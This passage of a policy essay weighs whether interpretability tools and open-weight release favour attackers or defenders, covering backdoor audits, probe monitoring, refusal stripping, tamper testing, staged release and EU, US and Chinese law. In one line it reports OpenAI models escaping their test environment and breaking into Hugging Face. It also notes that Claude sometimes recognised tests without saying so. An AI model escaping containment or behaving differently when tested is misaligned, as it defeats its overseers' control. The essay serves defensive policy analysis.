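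The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others, covers rarer and more destructive attacks. In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that a disaster has happened and work out which decisions led to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two imagined scenarios. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a major event means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper expects such an attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, and to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

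The prediction about the model would be wrong only if an attack used a well-protected closed model, so it is little help in judging how much open weights add. It could also come true without anyone using interpretability. The definition covers only terrorism, so a ransomware gang that did $2 billion of damage for profit would not count, although criminals may be best placed to use a better hacking model.

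### How the expected uplift changes

A rough calculation brings the domains together. Let *s* be the share of an attack's total cost that a better model could save, and *i* the fraction of that saving that interpretability adds beyond ordinary methods. Then

saving from interpretability = *s* × *i*

All the figures below are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Domain | *s* | *i* | Saving from interpretability |
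|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Biology | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Terrorist planning | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Cyber offence and biology would gain about equally from interpretability, but for opposite reasons. A better model can do most of a hacker's work, but ordinary training already provides most of the improvement. A model can save less of the work in biology, but interpretability could contribute more of the improvement there, because success is hard to check and genome models may contain knowledge that nobody has written down.

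If interpretability became good enough to account for the whole saving (*i* = 100%), the saving from interpretability would rise to 60% for cyber offence but only 15% for biology. If robots took over much of the laboratory work, *s* for biology might triple to 45%, and the saving from interpretability would rise from 3% to 9% without any advance in interpretability itself. Equal savings could still carry different dangers, because a successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, while many more people are ready to attempt cyberattacks.

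## Whether defenders gain more, and what should be published

Interpretability may make some attacks easier, but it makes open-weight models more dangerous on balance only if attackers gain more from it than defenders do. Marius Hobbhahn's *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* gives the fullest argument that defenders gain more, using reasoning taken from research on preventing pandemics.

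### The comparison with vaccines

Some scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them. Hobbhahn thinks this helps attackers more than defenders, because the dangerous virus then exists even if no vaccine against it ever works. Even a good vaccine may fail against a slightly altered virus or arrive too late, since a fast pandemic could infect much of the world within 100 days.

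A vaccine against a whole family of viruses is a better option, because nobody has to create or identify a particularly dangerous virus to develop it, and it may protect against related viruses that have not appeared yet. Masks and ventilation are safer still, because they work against many diseases and don't help anyone spread one.

Hobbhahn gives six reasons to think that interpretability is more like the broad vaccine than the engineered virus:

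1. A tool that explains a model improves safety immediately, because people can act on what they learn, for instance by switching off a dangerous model. Using the same information to make the model more capable takes further work.
2. The tools work on models of almost any ability, so researchers don't have to build a dangerous one first.
3. Researchers can use the tools during training, before anyone deploys the model, and may need to run only part of it.
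4. Methods developed for one kind of network often work on others.
5. If the tools became fast and automatic, they might catch a dangerous mechanism while it was still forming. Hobbhahn was unsure whether this would be realistic soon.
6. Making AI safe probably requires understanding it in detail, whereas developers can make it more capable by trying things and keeping whatever improves the score.

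Hobbhahn thought that a very good understanding of one narrow phenomenon might have almost none of this advantage. The post's example was Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them. Hobbhahn saw some chance that the study would eventually help developers train models faster, but still supported publishing it. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least because it concerned toy models far from the frontier.

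The "attackers" in this argument are mostly AI developers in a hurry. Whether the argument also applies to criminals with downloaded models depends on what defenders can do with interpretability tools and where they can use them.

### Audits of altered models

A hospital or bank that adopts an altered open-weight model has to trust whoever altered it, because that person may have added a backdoor. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have names advertising that their refusals have been removed. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads.

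The tools can make such a backdoor easier to find. Shone and Dunlap tested an AI auditor that missed 60% of hidden behaviours when it saw only the models' answers, and 25% when it had neuron readings. They also compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original, which requires both sets of weights. Anyone can usually get both for an open-weight model, but a customer of a closed model can get neither.

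Finding a backdoor is easier than switching it off. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch backdoors off by steering 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Adjustments based on an earlier Anthropic method for detecting backdoored models worked no better than random ones. Adjustments based on the backdoor's trigger, the input that sets it off, worked better, but a bank wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A bank that finds a backdoor should therefore probably discard the model and start again from the original.

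### Monitoring and checks before release

A company that hosts a model can look for signs of misuse in every conversation. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because neurons need no labels, a host could use them against a new kind of misuse on the first day and replace them with a trained classifier once it had collected enough examples.

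Monitoring must also be cheap if it is to cover every conversation. A separate monitoring model has to read the whole text again, whereas a probe uses activity that the hosted model has already produced. Prasad and colleagues cut the cost of checking factual claims about 90-fold by replacing a large model with probes. They were not looking for misuse, but even a tenth of that saving would make it much easier to screen every conversation.

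Developers can also use the tools before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a situation as a test without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

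In a separate exercise, AI agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using the baseline methods. But training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction, whether or not it is true, so a convincing description can be wrong. The researchers used other methods to confirm their findings from the Claude audit.

Fixing a fault is harder than finding one. Goodfire's work on Dolci, which Ai2 describes as tracing unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, identified several such behaviours but corrected only some of them.

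OpenAI is giving outsiders more opportunity to look for such faults. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A probe protects people only from the copy of a model that it runs on, and a criminal with a private copy has no reason to run the probe. An audit might stop a bank from adopting a model that leaks customers' data, but it doesn't protect the bank from a gang that attacks it with another model. Repairing a program protects more broadly, because the repaired program resists attack whatever the attacker uses, much as a vaccine protects the person who receives it no matter who released the virus.

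Monitoring may also push misuse elsewhere. Let *h* be the share of misuse that takes place on hosted services, and *d* the share of that misuse that monitoring stops. The share of all misuse stopped is

*h* × *d*

Suppose 90% of misuse happens on hosted services (*h*) and monitoring stops 80% of that misuse (*d*). Monitoring then stops 72% of all misuse. If misusers switch to private copies until only 30% of misuse is on hosted services, monitoring stops 24%, even though it is as accurate as before.

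Hobbhahn's sixth reason holds up best under this test. Attackers can improve a model by ordinary training without understanding it, so interpretability helps them less than it helps auditors. His second reason also holds, because studying a published model doesn't create a new danger the way engineering a virus does. But a method that works on many networks will also work on a model that a criminal has downloaded, and agents that speed up an audit can also speed up attempts to alter a model. Checks during training help only if the developer acts on the results before publishing the weights.

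Whether the first reason holds depends on what the misuser wants. Defenders do benefit sooner if the misuser wants a model that is better at hacking, because improving that skill takes a lot of work beyond reading the model's neurons. But if the misuser wants the model to stop refusing requests, a discovery about how it refuses could be useful to both sides on the same day.

Today's interpretability tools therefore probably help defenders more than attackers, mainly because they are better at finding faults in models than at adding skill to them. If that changed, better audits would not make up for the added danger, because audits protect people from different harms.

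### Saxe's case for wide access

If an interpretability tool made an open-weight model better at hacking, defenders could use the improved model too. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders gain more than attackers when models with strong hacking skills are widely available. The post is about access to models, not interpretability, but its argument would apply to a model improved by any method.

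Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. And they have more reason to adopt AI quickly, because they are already losing. According to Saxe, a skilled and well-funded team can break into any organisation it likes without using AI, so AI adds less to its abilities.

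That last point applies only to the best attackers. A less skilled group that could not break into a bank last year may be able to with a better model, which would add to the bank's risk even though experts could already break in.

Saxe also argues that attackers have had AI that can write convincing fake messages for several years, but it has not transformed their operations. In a second post, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe recalls earlier fears about strong encryption and public security tools such as Metasploit, which packages known attacks so that people can test their own networks. Each time, Saxe writes, the view that such technology helps defenders won because it was correct.

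These precedents may not apply to AI agents. Metasploit needs a person who knows how to use it, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro completed some attacks on simulated networks by itself. The evidence on attackers' behaviour also stops at the start of July, four months before anyone could download that model. Saxe accepts that locking down a frontier model might one day make sense, if the evidence supported it.

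Saxe wants closed models with strong hacking skills to be widely available, but with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on such a service because its staff would be watching for them. Saxe admits that attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and train them to be better at hacking, and that stronger American ones would give attackers more capability that they could use unobserved. Saxe still wants US companies to publish them, mainly because much of the democratic world may otherwise run its computers with Chinese models. This argument is about which risk is worse, and doesn't show that defenders gain more from open weights.

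### Whether defenders can repair fast enough

A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models now, before models with similar skills become available without safeguards. AISI measured that gap at four to seven months, but whether this is long enough depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose the number of vulnerable machines halves every *k* months. After *t* months, the share still vulnerable is

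(1/2)^(*t*/*k*)

| Time for vulnerable machines to halve | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

The halving times are invented, but they show that a fast defender gains a lot from a few months' notice and a slow one gains much less. Large technology companies may be near the top of the table, while a small hospital with old equipment may be near the bottom or unable to install the repair.

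Some weaknesses also have no software fix. Saxe's own list of priorities includes administrators' login pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts with too many privileges and logins that require only a password. A model can find these in minutes, but fixing them requires people to agree to change how they work. The newsletter Risky Business calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle", but it also calls the alternative, better security across government and business, "a heavy lift".

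In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* rejected the argument that defenders would not be ready before an open-weight model caught up with Mythos. It objected that critics were basing a broad policy on many unknowns, and that the policy might leave defenders less prepared. That is a fair criticism of a blanket ban, but an open-weight model has since caught up with Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Defenders did have limited time to prepare, though nobody knows how many were not ready.

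*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI attacker doesn't have to succeed often. The paper considers criminals who want money from as many victims as possible and are limited mainly by a shortage of skilled people. If an attempt costs *c* and a success brings in *v*, the attack pays whenever the chance of success is greater than *c* / *v*. AISI's successful runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. If every attempt cost that much and a success brought in $50,000, an invented figure, one success in about 1,190 attempts would cover the cost.

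This makes attacks hard to deter, but repairs can still reduce the damage. If defenders cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would produce 10 victims instead of 100. The average attempt would still bring in $50, slightly more than it cost, so the attacks might continue, but they would do 90% less damage.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need hacking agents to predict how attacks will happen. They propose confining these agents to monitored cyber ranges and using the findings to train agents that can only defend. It may be difficult to build an agent that can recognise a flaw but not exploit it, because the two skills are closely related.

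### Publishing, sharing or withholding

The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on who can see the research. The main debate over access took place in 2023 and was mostly about whether interpretability would speed up AI development, but some of the arguments also apply to misuse.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares argued for sharing interpretability research within trusted groups. Soares supported the research and thought the field was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable. Making it private then would have slowed its growth. But Soares expected the field to reach such insights before it made AI safe, and wanted researchers to stop publishing openly before it reached them. They would form a network across several organisations, share freely within it and promise not to use what they learned to build more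 powerful AI. Soares thought it much more urgent to stop people from publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

One critic replied that this underestimated the harm done by secrecy. Interpretability produces software as well as ideas, and software gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. The critic preferred a future in which AI development was six months further ahead but everyone could easily look inside their models. Another worried that if cautious researchers held back, the people building the most advanced systems would be those who cared least about the risks.

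Others thought Soares's network should start preparing early. One suggested lists of trusted people, confidentiality agreements and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that these would slow research. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had already proposed an encrypted library, partly because an AI trained on the internet could learn how researchers planned to inspect it.

A trusted group becomes less secure as it grows. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking a result, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. One leak may be enough to spread the result, because people can copy a method as easily as weights. A group of 20 is less likely to leak, but it would lose most of the outside testing and improvement that Soares's critic valued.

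Hobbhahn and a co-author proposed deciding case by case whether to publish a result. Researchers would publish most work, but if a result might greatly increase capabilities, they would first show it to a few people they trusted. The two considered probes fairly safe to publish, and further examples of a known kind of mechanism even safer. They considered a basic insight into how networks learn riskier, because it could lead to new designs. They advised caution when in doubt, since nobody can take back a published result. Having published five minor results without causing harm is also only weak evidence that publishing a major one would be safe, because a few discoveries have most of the impact.

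Nanda thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding afterwards whether to publish it, and that a researcher whose result would be harmful to publish should usually have worked on something else. Nanda wanted a large, open field and worried that newcomers were wasting time on unlikely dangers. Stephen Casper also thought it was often better to avoid work that was too risky to publish, and added that many ways of making models easier to understand made them less capable. By contrast, one commenter called Anthropic's research on the internal mechanisms of language models "great" but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it also inspired people to design better models.

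When the concern is misuse, withholding a better way to remove refusals would protect almost nobody, since thousands of models without refusals are already public. The case for withholding a tested recipe for making a particular open-weight model much better at hacking is stronger, because the recipe would save a misuser the experiments needed to find it. The developer could not repair the copies people had already downloaded, so even a long delay in publishing might only postpone the harm. The researchers could still publish the general method and demonstrate it on a harmless skill.

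Withholding a general tool is harder to justify. After Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on a large model in 2024, Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the non-profit Palisade Research, predicted that within one or two years this line of work would make models easier to adapt. Goodfire's Silico now offers something like this. But because ordinary fine-tuning was already cheap, keeping Anthropic's method secret would have done little to hinder misuse, and it would have deprived anyone trying to build a tamper-resistant safeguard or audit a downloaded model of a useful tool.

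### Goodfire's limits and what is already public

Goodfire's Ember service let customers steer two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material or malicious behaviour, and filtered what customers typed and what the models replied. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features had to apply for access.

These limits worked only inside the service. In January 2025, Goodfire released the sparse autoencoders behind Ember for anyone to download, to speed up research (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). In the announcement, the company did not say whether it had removed any harmful features. Even if it had, anyone running the files on their own computer could avoid Ember's filters. People can also use the larger model's features, including for steering, on the public site Neuronpedia without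 running the files themselves.

Ember's limits were still useful, because they kept people with bad intentions from doing this work on Goodfire's computers and made casual misuse less convenient. They could not stop anyone willing to download the files, but no one has shown that such a person could use the files to make Llama better at hacking.

Silico, Goodfire's newer service, relies more on controlling who uses it, and customers have to request access. The *Silico Terms of Use* forbid illegal use and allow the company to suspend anyone whose activity poses a security risk. Customers can bring their own models, which makes it much harder to remove dangerous features in advance. Goodfire would have to refuse a customer who intended misuse at the start, or notice what the customer was doing later.

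Goodfire keeps publishing research on open-weight models. The neuron study by Tigges and colleagues came with an online atlas of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata published audit results for another Qwen model, and Goodfire has also described how it adapted its tools to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Neuronpedia's list of public tools also includes some from Alibaba and OpenAI, so a misuser would still have plenty of published work to use if Goodfire stopped publishing.

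### How the large companies decide

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have a public rule for which interpretability results it will share. Anthropic publishes a lot. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished versions of their tool for popular open-weight models, so an outside auditor can use the same method Anthropic used on Claude. Anthropic may also be withholding results, and without a public rule, outsiders can't tell what it would do if a method made models much better at hacking.

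Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. Security researchers often give software companies the same chance. When a model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the delay can protect every user, because OpenAI can install the fix before attackers learn of the problem. The developer of an open-weight model can use the delay to prepare a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep using it.

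## Release decisions and protection outside the model

The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that others have downloaded, so its most important safety decisions come before release. Better interpretability tools would affect those decisions mainly by making models cheaper to alter. If tuning a downloaded model for hacking cost a tenth as much, only some safeguards would keep working.

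Making refusals cheaper to remove would hardly matter, because they already offer so little protection. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, with a few thousand dollars of computing. Adding skill to a model costs more, so a tenfold fall in price could put it within reach of people who can't afford it today.

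### Testing the model an attacker could make

A model that looks safe when its developer finishes it can become dangerous after someone alters it. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to test models after tampering, which includes fine-tuning, steering, editing the weights and removing parts of the model. As of March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Tamper-resistance researchers have also concentrated on fine-tuning, so there is less evidence about how well safeguards withstand other kinds of tampering.

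AI companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of likely misusers. The examples include fine-tuning and giving the model extra tools, but not steering. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that signatories must consider forecasts of computing use and algorithmic efficiency, which seem to include the prospect of cheaper tuning.

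A developer could add interpretability to such a test by giving two teams the same model and budget. One team would use ordinary fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The other would also have probes, neuron labels and steering. This second team would look for knowledge that unlearning had only hidden, and for cases where the model's internal activity pointed to a better answer than the one it gave. It could then use these findings to choose training examples or score the model's attempts. Finally, both teams would test their models on a cyber range that neither had used for training.

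The developer would then repeat the exercise with ten times the budget, to imitate a tenfold fall in cost without waiting for one. In this invented example, it worries about groups with $100,000 to spend and considers a model too dangerous if it completes 30% of attacks:

| Method | Attacks completed, $100,000 budget | Attacks completed, $1 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 15% |
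| Fine-tuning with interpretability tools | 12% | 40% |

A developer that tried only ordinary fine-tuning would publish the model, because even $1 million leaves it well below the limit. But the interpretability team exceeds the limit with $1 million, so if its methods became ten times cheaper, a group with $100,000 could do the same. Let *C* be the lowest cost at which either team makes the model too dangerous, *B* the budget of the attackers the developer worries about, and *m* the fall in cost it wants to allow for. It should delay release if

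*C* ÷ *m* ≤ *B*

In the example, *C* is at most $1 million, *m* is 10 and *B* is $100,000, so the developer should wait. It could use the time to retrain the model on filtered data or give defenders early access. The case for waiting would be much weaker if attackers could instead download another model that did equally well after the same treatment.

The result also depends on how many attempts the teams make. If a model's true success rate is 30%, there is about a 15% chance that it will succeed at most once in ten attempts, so a developer that ran only ten could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Teams also can't try every kind of tampering. Casper and colleagues note that even ordinary fine-tuning has many settings, and that a safeguard can withstand some attacks and fail against others.

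### Why an old test can become wrong

A test measures what people can do with a model on the day of the test, but the weights remain available for years. If the cost of making a model dangerous halves every *h* years, attackers will be able to afford it after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C* ÷ *B*)

If the cost halves every year, that takes about 3.3 years with the figures above. A single new tool that cut the cost tenfold would make the old conclusion wrong at once. Similar surprises have happened before. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples, combined with more reasoning, raised models' capabilities considerably above their advertised results.

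When a new tool appears, the developer of a closed model can repeat the test and tighten its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat the test, but can then only warn people. Defenders could still use the warning to prepare, and the developer would learn whether it had allowed for a large enough fall in cost. If its estimates kept turning out too high, it should use a larger *m* for its next model.

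### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code lists this among the safety measures companies must consider, with access starting with registered users and widening after successful monitoring. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. In a later essay for Transformer, they suggest developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

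Z.ai did something similar when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access. A hosted stage passes the tenfold test because customers don't have the weights and so can't tune them. That protection ends when the developer publishes the weights, and two weeks is a short time for repairs. If the number of vulnerable machines halved every month, about 71% would still be vulnerable when the weights came out, or about 89% if it halved every three months.

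Monitoring during the hosted stage can fail too. Risky Business describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the services flagged only ten breaches of their rules, and the hacker carried on each time. According to the newsletter, this is because criminal hacking and authorised security testing look the same to someone who doesn't know the user's purpose. A developer that saw little misuse in a few weeks of monitoring could therefore have missed a lot of it.

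Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises between open and closed release. A developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own servers, but attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Another option is to publish the weights in encrypted form and run the model without decrypting them. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is at least 28,000 times too large for them.

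### Removing altered copies and tracing their origins

Hosting sites can delete models that break their rules, but Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to identify these models reliably. Tech Against Terrorism's September count found more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without safeguards, which suggests how much the sites would have to check. Testing each model thoroughly would be expensive, especially if the site also had to find out what people could turn it into with more training.

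Cheaper tuning would make it harder for a hosting site to keep up with removing banned models. If people upload 10 banned models a day and the site takes 30 days to find each one, about 300 will be online at any time. If cheaper tools raised uploads to 100 a day, the site would have to find each one within three days to keep the total at 300. Deleting a rare model that needed expensive extra training could do more good, because fewer people could replace it, but a tenfold fall in cost would weaken that advantage. People who already have a deleted model's file can also keep sharing it elsewhere.

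War on the Rocks, a national security publication, urges Congress to start extending software liability to the distribution of AI models. It leaves open how much responsibility a site like Hugging Face should bear, but objects that nobody is now responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models. Liability might make large sites more careful, but it would have less effect on anonymous uploaders and foreign sites.

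Light fine-tuning may be less of a problem for methods that trace a model's origins. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the tuned model should still resemble the original. Developers can also put watermarks in the weights, though it is hard to make one that is difficult both to notice and to remove. If someone instead trains a new model on the old one's answers, comparing the weights may not reveal the connection.

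An investigator usually needs a copy of a model, though, or at least some of its output, to trace it. Tracing could therefore help a bank learn what is inside a product it bought, or help police who have seized a computer. It would not stop an attack by a gang that kept its model private.

### The law in the European Union

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the Commission interprets the AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A developer that publishes a model under a truly free and open licence can be exempt from some paperwork, including technical documentation for the authorities. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic computer calculations), and the Commission can add equally capable models that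 were trained with less computation.

EU rules require developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Developers also have to protect the models from theft, a duty that makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. The rules cover companies based outside the EU if they make a model available there, including as a download.

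The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. Its powers include demanding documents, getting access to a model, ordering corrections and having a model withdrawn (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

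The Act does much less about people who alter a published model. In the Commission's view, they take on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The attempts in *Deep Ignorance* to restore filtered biology knowledge used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, which would put them roughly 600 times below the limit. Methods that needed a tenth of the computing would be 6,000 times below it. The limit spares small companies a lot of bureaucracy, and criminals would ignore the duties anyway, but it means that the EU's protection depends almost entirely on what the original developer does before release.

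### The law in the United States and China

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework for developing or deploying open-weight models. President Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety reporting, and the government's guidelines for managing AI risk were voluntary. Since then, the Commerce Department has used export controls to restrict two closed Anthropic models, but that worked because Anthropic could switch them off. Z.ai is on the department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies, but it still published a model that Americans can download.

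Congress has been more interested in competing with Chinese open-weight models than in restricting open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American AI.

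China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues wrote that the rules focused mostly on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the dangers of advanced models. China's government supports open release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the best open-weight models available outside China might improve more slowly.

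Developers can also restrict use through a licence, but this may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, yet the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone willing to break into a bank, however much it costs to tune the model.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, much of the American technology industry campaigned against restrictions on open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the interpretability company Goodfire.

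The letter argues that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. It also says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders who can examine a model can find faults and develop safeguards. It accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that a ban is the wrong response.

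The case for outside examination is reasonable because much of the research on neurons and hidden behaviour depends on open weights. However, finding a fault doesn't repair the copies that criminals have. Recent evidence also supported the letter's other argument, that closed models are not safe by default. Gao reports that OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. This incident involved no open weights, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, but OpenAI could at least stop running its own models.

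Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, action against companies that copy American models by training on the models' answers, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

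Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions, and thought the tests would have to be global to work.

The reply does not explain what should happen when an open-weight model fails a test. If the developer is not allowed to publish the model, and cheap fine-tuning can remove every available safeguard, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on the most capable open models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August blog post on Astral Codex Ten, found Anthropic's position ambiguous for a similar reason, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

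Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from stricter rules for open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, fear rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Many of the letter's signatories also have commercial interests, because they sell chips, hosting or products that use open models. Both sides' safety arguments still have to be judged on the evidence. Amodei's proposal has an advantage here, because a test could show that a particular model was safe enough to publish. The test would have to allow for future advances in tuning, though, because a model that passed could otherwise become dangerous a year later.

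### The House report and foreign models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They worried that AI models would be even harder to trace, because companies can rename and adapt a model and build it into other products.

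According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including a bill of materials that lists the AI models inside a product, a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures would help a government department find out which AI models it was running, and they would still have some use if tuning became cheaper, but criminals would not disclose the models they use.

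The chairmen also recommend an American open-weight programme. This could reduce dependence on China, but it is in tension with their warning about Z.ai's model, since anyone could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model in the same way. As an example of the harm they fear, they cite an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence about open weights only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy, because DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service.

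A law that covers only one country's developers leaves foreign models available. The open-weight models that did best in AISI's tests were all Chinese, so a US ban on publishing weights would not have kept any of them from attackers. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, says a wide range of Chinese organisations develop such models, so the supply does not depend on one company. These organisations also have reasons to keep releasing them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories adopt AI, and that data from those factories can improve the models.

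The effect of a national restriction therefore depends on how soon a comparable foreign model appears. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, so withholding gpt-oss would have gained very little time. A ban on publishing the weights of today's best closed American models would gain several months, because no foreign open-weight model matches them yet.

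Restrictions on chips might lengthen that time by making it harder for Chinese companies to train strong models, as Amodei argues. They would help less if tuning took a tenth of the computing power, because fewer chips would then be enough to improve a model that is already public. International agreement could help more, and Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on biological weapons may be possible because both countries would benefit.

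### Repairing software during the lead

Repaired software resists attack no matter how little the attacker spent on tuning a model, and closed models' lead over open-weight ones gives defenders time to make repairs. Astral Codex Ten puts that lead at about six months, in line with AISI's estimate for hacking. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve the security of open-source software.

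Cheaper tuning could still hurt defenders by shortening their lead. If the number of vulnerable machines halves every three months, 31% are still vulnerable after a five-month lead. If attackers could tune open-weight models to the same level after only two months, 63% would still be vulnerable. Repairs pass the tenfold test, but a plan that relies on having six months to make them may not.

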